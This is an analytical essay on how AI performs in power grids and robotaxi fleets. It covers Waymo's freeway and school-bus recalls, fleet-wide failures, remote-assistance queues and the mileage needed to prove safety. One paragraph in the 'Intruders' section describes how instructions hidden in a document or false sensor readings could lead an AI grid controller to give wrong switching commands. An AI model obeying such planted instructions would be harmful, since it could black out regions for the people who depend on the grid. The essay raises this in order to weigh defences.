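More capable AI might have helped earlier. In the half hour before the collapse, operators calmed two episodes of unstable power flows, and their measures also raised the voltage. Software that detected the combined danger might have advised them to connect more reactors in time. But it would have needed the right data, and pv magazine reports that operators had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators supplied.

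### When many controllers react alike

Rooftop solar panels added to the trouble in Spain. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, showed small systems switching themselves off as the voltage rose. This protected each inverter, but homes that had been generating their own power then drew it from the grid. Grid operators could neither see nor control most of these inverters.

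AI could produce the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose 100,000 homes have batteries that charge at 5 kW, and their software reacts to a fall in the electricity price. If they all start charging at once, demand jumps by

100,000 × 5 kW = 500 MW

which is more than the first major loss of generation in Spain. Spreading the start times randomly over ten minutes would reduce the jump to about 50 MW a minute, which is much easier for power stations to follow.

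Random delays are useful when controllers make a reasonable decision at a bad moment, but less useful when the decision itself is wrong. If thousands of buildings use the same general-purpose model, their controllers may all make the same mistake in response to an unusual price or weather warning. Engineers can look up the voltage at which an ordinary inverter switches off, but a learned controller may have no documented threshold. Testing one controller thoroughly won't reveal the problem, so developers need to simulate thousands of them together on a model of the grid.

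A large grid failure also affects other systems. The Iberian blackout disrupted trains, telecommunications and traffic signals, and dark signals are a problem for robotaxis as well as human drivers.

### Intruders

An intruder might take control of any switch that an operator can control remotely. AI can help attackers find weaknesses faster and with less expertise, and old industrial equipment is often hard to update. Adding AI to the control system creates further openings, because false sensor readings or instructions hidden in a document could cause the AI to give the wrong command even if the intruder has no access to the switches.

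Advisory systems are safer in this respect because an attacker also has to fool a person, but an operator looking at the same false readings may well agree with the advice. Keeping a model off the internet and denying it direct access to switches reduces the danger. EPRI's alarm tool, for example, can run without an external connection and keeps operational data separate from the language model.

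### Should AI be allowed to act?

The best argument for letting AI act without human approval is that people are sometimes too slow or too busy to supervise it well. Spain's operators had only seconds to react, and Google's operators had so many recommendations to carry out that they asked for automatic control. Requiring approval can also create a false sense of safety if people approve hundreds of routine suggestions and stop reading them.

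The argument for having AI only recommend actions, and leaving decisions to people, is strongest where a mistake could spread. A bad switching decision could black out a whole region, rather than affect one building as a bad cooling decision does. Investigators would then need records, which Wilden's expert says most utilities don't have. People can also notice when a recommendation makes no sense because of something the sensors don't report, such as a repair crew working on a line.

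How much control to give AI therefore depends on how fast the danger develops and how far a mistake can spread. When AI reviews tomorrow's maintenance, a person has hours to check its work, so there is little reason to remove the person. Emergency voltage control has to be automatic, but simple devices with known settings are easier to trust with it than a language model. AI can help most between these extremes, when operators have a few minutes to choose among trillions of ways to reroute power.

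Before letting AI make those choices, a grid operator could run it in the control room for a year without connecting it to the switches, and compare its decisions with the staff's. This would reveal many ordinary mistakes, but probably not how the AI would handle something like the Iberian blackout, which was the first of its kind in Europe.

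## Why are open environments hard, and would more intelligence solve it?

A power grid may go decades between failures of a new kind, but a large robotaxi fleet meets unfamiliar situations every week. Some of the resulting mistakes come from misunderstanding the scene, and better AI could prevent many of those. Others come from physical limits and from what other people do. It is also hard to show that a rare failure won't happen.

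### Rare situations add up

In May 2026, Waymo recalled robotaxis that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In a robotaxi recall, the company usually sends its cars new software. But Waymo had no final fix yet, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps, as NHTSA noted in its reply.

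A flooded fast road is one of the many situations in the long tail. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. After a fleet has driven M miles, the number of kinds it has never met is about

10,000 × e^(−M / 100 million)

After 100 million miles, about 3,700 kinds of situation are still new to the fleet, and it will meet one of them every 27,000 miles. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at roughly 2 million miles a week in late 2025. At that pace, the fleet would meet a new kind of situation about 74 times a week. Another 100 million miles of experience would reduce that to about 27 times a week.

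These numbers are invented, and real roads are harder. Some situations are far rarer than others, so the fleet learns less from each extra mile than from the one before. But most surprises are harmless, and a car can handle many of them without having seen them before. Developers hope broad training will help with the rest.

### Change, hidden objects and other people

A model learns from past data, but the place where it works keeps changing. A warehouse robot that learned to lift cardboard boxes may drop them when a supplier switches to slippery plastic wrap. A freeway lane that was open in every training recording may be closed tonight. The machine's own software changes too, and a component that worked well with last month's version may not work well with this month's.

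Some dangers stay hidden until it is almost too late to react. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries. The SUV presumably hid the child from the car's sensors, but NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) mentions other clues to the danger, including other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby during drop-off hours. The regulator is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given these conditions.

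People also react to the machine, so it has to predict how they would respond to moves it hasn't made yet. When a car creeps towards a crossing, a waiting pedestrian may step back or take the slow approach as an invitation to cross. People's reactions also change over time. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis always brake for them, more will step out, and a model trained on older data will underestimate how many do.

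### Small errors, short deadlines and permanent harm

In a closed loop, one error can cause more. Suppose a car learned to steer from recordings of people driving in the middle of their lane. If it drifts half a metre to the side, it sees the road from an angle that the recordings rarely include, and its next steering command is more likely to be wrong.

Let ε be the chance of going wrong at each step and T the number of steps. If the car always recovers at once, it will make an average of εT bad steps. If it never recovers, the average rises to about

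εT² / 2

If a car has a 0.001 chance (ε) of making an error at each decision and makes ten decisions a second, it will average about 0.1 bad steps in ten seconds if it recovers from each error immediately, and about 5 if it never recovers. Real cars fall somewhere in between, because developers train them to recover.

A car can have very little time to recover. At 65 mph, it covers 29 metres a second. If it first detects a row of cones 150 metres ahead, it has about five seconds to recognise the closure, find a gap in the next lane and merge. If it asked a remote worker for help and the answer took ten seconds, it would be 140 metres past the first cone when the answer arrived.

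Finally, machines can cause permanent harm, for example if a robot tips boiling water over someone. Developers therefore can't let them learn about the worst cases by trial and error in the real world. A low average error rate may also be unacceptable if the remaining errors happen where people are working on the road.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

*Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025, after years of autonomous driving there. The first construction-zone incidents in Waymo's recall filing happened in Phoenix the following April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded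 to closures.

Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the failures may have occurred because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo's software update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff help more if a car entered one.

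All the driverless cars had the update by 29 June. According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but press reports date the gradual return of rides to late July, so the early trips probably carried no paying passengers. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) covered the return on 29 July.

It lasted a little over three months. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the second incident to the following day. A car on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

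California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November and announced the order on 17 November. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars kept entering zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment were present. Waymo then also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but has kept testing on freeways with a trained person in the driver's seat.

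Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The lack of injuries is weak evidence of safety, because the result might have been different if someone had been working in the path of one of the cars. The word "isolated" is harder to defend, because the June recall filing lists 13 entries in April and May alone.

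On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026), covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One again concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The new freeway filing lists 11 entries into closed lanes (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026). As of 28 November, Waymo had no final fix for this problem, and its driverless cars were still off the freeways.

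### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

When a US school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers generally have to stop, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off.

Waymo traced the problem to an interaction between two parts of its software. One was a long-standing feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The other, released in August 2025, was a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions.

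Waymo updated the cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 to prioritize staying stopped over getting out of the way. In December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. But its cars kept illegally passing school buses in Austin. The school district had documented 19 violations by the time of the recall, including one in which a car drove on while a student was still crossing. The district asked Waymo not to operate during pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo declined and said it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January, the district's count had reached 23, Education Week (2026) reported.

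The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes a later incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

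In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### Why didn't the fixes generalise?

Investigators have documented at least two causes of the school bus mistake. In autumn 2025, the software gave too much priority to getting out of the bus's way. In January, the car stopped correctly, asked for help and received a wrong answer from someone in Michigan. Changing the software's priorities could do little to prevent the second kind of failure. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the other incidents.

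The documented freeway failures also varied. Cars in Phoenix missed signs at closed ramps, while those in the Bay Area drove between cones. The causes of the November entries are less clear. Waymo had no final fix, which suggests it was still working out what had gone wrong, although it may have known the cause and needed more time to test a solution.

A plausible explanation for both cases is that Waymo fixed particular causes of cars entering closed lanes, but many others remained. The public wants the car to stay out of a closed lane whatever the cause. Crews also set up closures differently, so software that handles the arrangements seen in April and May may still misread one in November.

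Another possibility is that the summer fix greatly reduced the failure rate but still left some cars driving into construction zones. Comparing the 13 entries in the first filing with the 11 in the second isn't enough to tell, because the cars may have passed far more closures in one period than in the other. If they passed five times as many after the fix, for example, the failure rate would have fallen by about 83%.

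### What better understanding could fix

An ordinary driver knows that a lane may be closed because people are working in it. If the gap between two cones is unusually wide, the driver can look for other signs of a closure, such as a lorry with a flashing arrow or people in orange vests, and will stay out. A car with the same understanding would not need a separate fix for each arrangement of cones. It could also work out that police cars weaving across the lanes are slowing traffic, even if it had never seen a traffic break.

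Many of Waymo's documented failures look like this. To handle ramp signs, hand signals and floodwater, a car must recognise them and understand why they matter, and general-purpose models are improving quickly at both. Better understanding of intentions would also help. For example, a model that understood why a school bus stops should not conclude that its driver wants the car to move.

However, the incident of 12 January suggests that intelligence isn't enough. Human drivers passed the same bus five times, though most of them presumably knew the rule. The car asked the remote worker directly about the one fact that mattered, and the worker still gave the wrong answer. The NTSB hasn't determined why. The worker may have had a poor view of the bus, had too little time, or been careless. A more intelligent car might have recognised the signals without asking, but it too would have needed a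 clear view and enough time.

Delay is a particular problem for large models, so Waymo uses a fast encoder rather than its driving VLM for immediate responses. Faster chips and better distillation should reduce the delay, so this limit on what intelligence can do for cars is probably temporary.

### What it could not fix

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is its reaction time and a is how hard it brakes. Better AI can shorten the reaction time, but the second part of the formula depends on speed, tyres and the road surface. The following distances assume hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared:

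| Speed | Instant reaction | 0.25-second reaction | 1.5-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 3 m | 5 m | 13 m |
| 25 mph | 9 m | 12 m | 26 m |
| 65 mph | 60 m | 68 m | 104 m |

Suppose a child runs out 8 metres in front of a car travelling at 25 mph. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the child at full speed. A computer that reacts in a quarter of a second will hit the child at about 16 mph, and even one that reacts instantly will hit the child at 8 mph. Quick reactions make a big difference, but they don't require general intelligence.

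Intelligence is more useful before the child appears. A car that recognised that double-parked vehicles outside a school might hide a child could slow to 20 mph, and with a quarter-second reaction it would then stop within 8 metres. But to be sure of stopping for a child who steps out 1 metre ahead, it would have to pass every parked vehicle at about 5 mph, which few passengers or other drivers would tolerate. A more intelligent car can estimate the risk better and slow down where the risk is higher, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable to keep travel speeds practical.

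A more intelligent model could also only partly make up for failed sensors. If mud covers a camera, a good model can detect the problem, rely on the other sensors and slow down. But if several sensors fail on a freeway, even stopping is dangerous, because the drivers behind may not expect it. Spare sensors and a backup computer would help more than a cleverer model.

Better models should predict people's actions more accurately, but only up to a point. They may learn to recognize from posture when a pedestrian is about to cross, though they will have much less evidence to use if the pedestrian hasn't decided yet.

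### A third of crashes, or most of them?

In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, estimated that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of crashes if they had perfect sensors and were never incapacitated but otherwise drove like people. Its researchers sorted more than 5,000 crashes by the driver's mistakes. Failures to see or notice something accounted for 24%, and drivers who were drunk, asleep or otherwise incapacitated accounted for another 10%.

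Most of the others involved mistakes that good eyesight doesn't prevent, such as driving too fast for the conditions, misjudging what another driver would do, or swerving badly. The institute argued that self-driving cars would avoid these crashes only if developers designed them to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition that includes self-driving companies, replied that developers were already doing so. They design their cars to obey speed limits, for example, and to choose better evasive manoeuvres than people do. By the coalition's count, including such crashes would raise the preventable share to about 72%.

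The institute's estimate of a third is roughly what better perception and constant alertness would achieve alone, while the coalition's 72% assumes that developers also succeed in preventing many of the remaining crashes. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes fits the coalition's view better, but it compares the crash rate of one company's cars with a human benchmark and doesn't measure the share of all crashes that automation would prevent.

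Still, the institute was right to separate perception from decision-making. Waymo's filings describe cars that prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of a construction zone, and getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped. A more intelligent model might weigh such aims better, but only if its developers had trained it to pursue the right ones, because a car built to hurry will take more risks however well it understands the road.

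### The burden of proof

Even if a developer built a model that understood roads as well as an expert driver, regulators and passengers would still need evidence that it drove safely, and more evidence after each major update. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove.

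The feature that kept cars out of a bus's way did not cause the school-bus failure until Waymo changed the prediction method. The new method may well have been better on average, but it combined badly with the older feature. Replacing the whole driving model with a more intelligent one would be a much bigger change, with more opportunities for bad combinations like this.

More capable AI could also help developers gather safety evidence, for example by searching recordings for near misses or inventing difficult tests. But developers would need to check that those tests predicted what happened on real roads. Waymo's school-bus fix passed the company's validation in November 2025, but cameras on Austin's school buses then recorded its cars still driving past stopped buses.

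## What happens when a whole fleet shares software and remote staff?

The school-bus fault affected all of Waymo's driverless cars because they ran the same software. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, so one driver's misunderstanding of the school-bus rule doesn't cause thousands of others to break it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause makes many machines fail together. The cause can be anything the machines share, such as software, a map, a phone network or the remote staff who assist them.

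In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and both cars wrongly predicted how it would move. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a milder case, in which 23 Waymo cars lined up behind a van that had apparently parked in a traffic lane in San Francisco. A double solid line kept them from passing, though at least one of 23 human drivers would probably have crossed it.

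### The same average, a different worst day

Imagine two fleets of 1,000 cars. In the first, each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day, independently of the others. On average, one car stalls per day, and more than five stall on the same day only about once every four and a half years. In the second fleet, all the cars stall together on one day in 1,000 and none stall on the other days. The average is still one per day, but the worst day has 1,000 stalled cars.

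A city could handle the first fleet with one tow truck, yet both fleets have the same long-run averages. The second could easily look better at first, because it has a 48% chance of a perfect record over two years.

Real fleets fall somewhere in between. If n cars each stall with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two cars' stalls, the variance in the daily number of stalls is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

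The part in square brackets equals 1 when the cars fail independently. With a correlation of just 0.01, it rises to about 11 for 1,000 cars and 201 for 20,000, the number Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027. A weak correlation between cars therefore matters much more in a large fleet.

Human drivers aren't fully independent either, since ice or a power failure affects everyone on the road. But they respond differently, and some get through.

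### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

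They also worked for the first few hours of this outage. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that it detected dark traffic signals from noon, but that requests to remote staff did not far exceed their usual level until about 5 p.m. Replies then slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

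Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. That is about two stops per car, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, but people had to retrieve it in at least 63 cases.

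The city's account is more alarming. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

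Waiting for confirmation is sensible for one uncertain car, but it caused trouble when hundreds of cars did it on the same evening. Crash statistics would leave out most of this harm, because they don't record an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late as a Waymo collision.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

In remote assistance, distant staff give advice or confirmation to a vehicle that still drives itself. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only offer information and advice, and that a truck that gets no answer will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

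According to Waymo's reply, its staff answer questions that the cars send, rather than watching the cars continuously. The questions range from whether the interior is clean to how to get around an obstacle. Staff cannot steer or brake a car, and the car can reject their advice. A car usually resolves its question before anyone answers.

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, roughly half in the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once and not every agent can handle every kind of request. Human Progress takes the ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, and says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. That conclusion is fair for an ordinary day, but the ratio leaves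 few agents in reserve when many cars need help at once.

In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers and brakes. Delay is a serious danger because the driver sees the road late and the commands arrive late. If the signal takes a quarter of a second in each direction, a car at 25 mph travels more than 5 metres before it can respond to what the driver saw, even if the driver reacts instantly. Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February had used it only in training.

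*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found typical one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds between vehicles and remote staff. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. The delays matter less for remote assistance than the report implies. A quarter of a second makes little difference to a car stopped at a traffic light that has lost power, but a wait of several minutes for remote staff can block a junction.

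The office's argument about wrong answers is more persuasive. Every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, yet the Waymo car in Austin acted on a remote worker's wrong answer and drove past the school bus. A car can reject a path that would hit something it has detected, but rejecting a wrong answer is much harder when its software requested help because it could not reliably answer the question itself.

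### When questions arrive faster than answers

Suppose 20 agents are available to answer questions about dark signals, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 40 questions a minute. On a normal evening 20 arrive each minute, so nobody waits long. Then the power fails and 50 arrive each minute. If λ is the number arriving per minute and μ the number staff can answer, the number of cars waiting after t minutes is about

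Q = (λ − μ) × t

After half an hour, (50 − 40) × 30 = 300 cars are waiting, and a car joining the queue will wait 300 / 40 = 7.5 minutes. Even if the power came back then and questions fell to 20 a minute, the queue would take another 15 minutes to clear.

The numbers are invented, and a real queue can't grow for ever because the fleet has only so many cars. But stalled cars can trap others, which may then need help too. Suspending rides doesn't immediately end the requests for help, since empty cars still have to cross dark junctions to get home. This may be partly why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service.

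A small change can be enough to prevent a jam. In the example, five more agents or a fifth fewer questions would have kept the queue from growing. Waymo mostly chose to reduce the questions. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars enough context to send fewer questions, and an internal alert warns staff when questions about dark signals spike. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy.

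A more capable driving model would also request help from remote staff less often, but this could leave a fleet less prepared for unusual events. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly. If it employs only enough people for an ordinary day, an event that makes all the cars request help at once will overwhelm the staff sooner than it would a larger team.

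At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 50-minute waits with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that the companies can cope with an earthquake (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)).

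An earthquake could block roads, knock out traffic signals and cut the cars off from their remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the December outage also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo says a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. That is a reasonable fallback for one car, but if hundreds lost their connection at once, each would need its own place to stop.

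Fleets have stopped in both San Francisco and Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stalled in Wuhan, many in the middle of the road. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026)). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that passengers were stuck for hours and that videos showed other vehicles had hit some of the cars from behind, though the police knew of no injuries. China then stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

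### The Cruise collision

Stopping in the road is sometimes dangerous, but so is moving out of the way. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to roughly 7 mph.

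Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars the following month to change how they behaved after a crash. It estimated that the old software would have led to a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A small fleet could go years without one. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week in February 2026, and at that mileage the same rate would mean one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

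Cruise's response to regulators did further damage. Its staff knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day, but didn't mention it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, found that they had planned to show officials a video of it instead of describing it, but that connection problems disrupted the video in some meetings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a month later.

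The public still depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. When California officials first asked how many Waymo cars had stalled in the power failure, the company declined to answer, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). It released the figures three weeks later. The city still wants to know where the cars stopped and for how long, so it can plan for the next emergency.

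### Fifty cars on a dead-end street

People can also deliberately make a fleet fail without hacking anything. One evening in July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people on a long dead-end street in San Francisco, where they requested Waymo rides at once (Bedigan (2025)). The cars crowded the street, and Waymo disabled rides in the area until the next morning. Hong (2026) compares the prank to a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers overwhelm a website with requests.

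Each order was an ordinary ride request, so there was nothing suspicious for a more capable driving model to detect. The company's dispatch software has access to all the orders and could limit how many cars it sends to one street. Attackers could get around a limit by spreading their orders over several streets. The consequences would be worse if they targeted an evacuation route.

Because cars in a fleet behave alike, a method of blocking one can also be used on the others. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, describes a man in Denver who pulls in front of Waymo cars and traps them with traffic cones, which the cars treat as marking places they must not enter. Regulators have restricted Waymo's freeway driving because its cars ignored cones, but cars that obey cones more strictly will be easier to trap as well as safer around road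 workers.

### One update for every car

Shared software also has a large advantage, because a company can install a correction in every car it runs, while nobody can retrain all of a city's human drivers overnight. Within days of the power failure, Waymo was sending its whole fleet an update about outages. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that robotaxis can stay in service during a recall if the remedy is a software update. A company can also restrict the whole fleet while it works on a fix, as Waymo did on freeways.

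The same channel can deliver a new fault to every car. Developers can reduce this risk with a staged update, which goes to a few cars first and reaches the rest only if those cars perform well. Suppose a company with 4,000 cars tries an update on 200 of them for a week. At Waymo's mileage per car in February 2026, those 200 cars would drive about 270,000 miles. If the update caused a failure once every 100,000 miles on average, the trial would have a 93% chance of revealing it. If it caused one every 5 million miles, the chance would be 5%, yet the full fleet would have about one such failure a week once every car had the update. The trial would not reveal a fault that appears only in a blackout unless the power failed during that week.

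Waymo's updates seem to reach its cars gradually. The school-bus fix took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, and the fix for the towed pickup took more than three weeks. These dates don't show whether Waymo checked the first cars' performance before updating the rest. When an update repairs a dangerous fault, releasing it in stages also leaves some cars with the fault for longer.

Robotaxi companies don't appear to publish how often their updates introduce new faults. One documented case is the school-bus problem, which began with a new prediction method in August 2025. But recalls alone don't give a rate, because they leave out updates that caused no trouble and faults that nobody has noticed yet.

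It can be hard to tell whether even one update worked. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed freeway lanes, and that three cars entered a closure a few days later. California's regulators date a three-car entry near Burlingame to 5 November, the day before the update. If both accounts describe the same incident, it can't show whether the update worked. If they describe separate incidents, the update failed to keep three cars out of a closure.

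## How much driving shows that a vehicle is safe?

People in the United States drive about 92 million miles for every road death, so even a dangerous robotaxi fleet could drive a long way before it killed anyone. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

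### Miles without a death

Suppose deaths happen independently at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving M miles without one is then e^(−rM). A perfect record is good evidence only if a fleet with the human death rate would have been unlikely to achieve it. For 95% confidence, that fleet's chance of a perfect record has to be no more than 5%. For any confidence level C, the miles needed come from

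e^(−rM) = 1 − C

which gives

M = −ln(1 − C) / r

With 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence, this is

M = 3.00 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet drove 50.7 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace the fleet would cover the same distance in about 16 months.

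The formula assumes the best case, in which the fleet has no deaths. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion. Showing that a fleet has less than half the human death rate takes 550 million miles, even with no deaths.

The answer also depends on the human rate used for comparison. The figure of 1.09 covers deaths on all US roads, but a robotaxi company's record includes every crash that involves one of its cars. A comparable human rate therefore counts vehicles in fatal crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports 4,895 such vehicles over 222 billion miles of human driving on ordinary streets in and around Waymo's cities. That is about 2.2 per 100 million miles, which reduces the required distance to 136 million miles.

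Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in their first 50 million miles, up to the end of 2024. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have had a 33% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash, so the record was weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer.

### Why injuries give an answer sooner

Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones. On the human benchmark that Waymo uses, people have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet would need to drive only about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that the distance needed also shrinks as the gap between the fleet's crash rate and the human rate grows.

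Real fleets do have injury crashes, so researchers compare the number that happened with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo publishes this comparison on its Safety Impact page. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle. The counts below follow from the reductions that Waymo reports, and the ranges treat the human benchmark as exact:

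| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last row has the largest reduction and the widest range. A range that wide can come from a small number of crashes, as Waymo's tables for March 2026 illustrate. Over 220.6 million miles, they report 47 fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark, a 94% reduction. That implies about 50 crashes for human drivers and about 3 for Waymo.

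A fleet with a true average of five serious crashes over that distance could easily have had three by luck. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of k crashes when the average is μ:

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

The upper end of the range is the average at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

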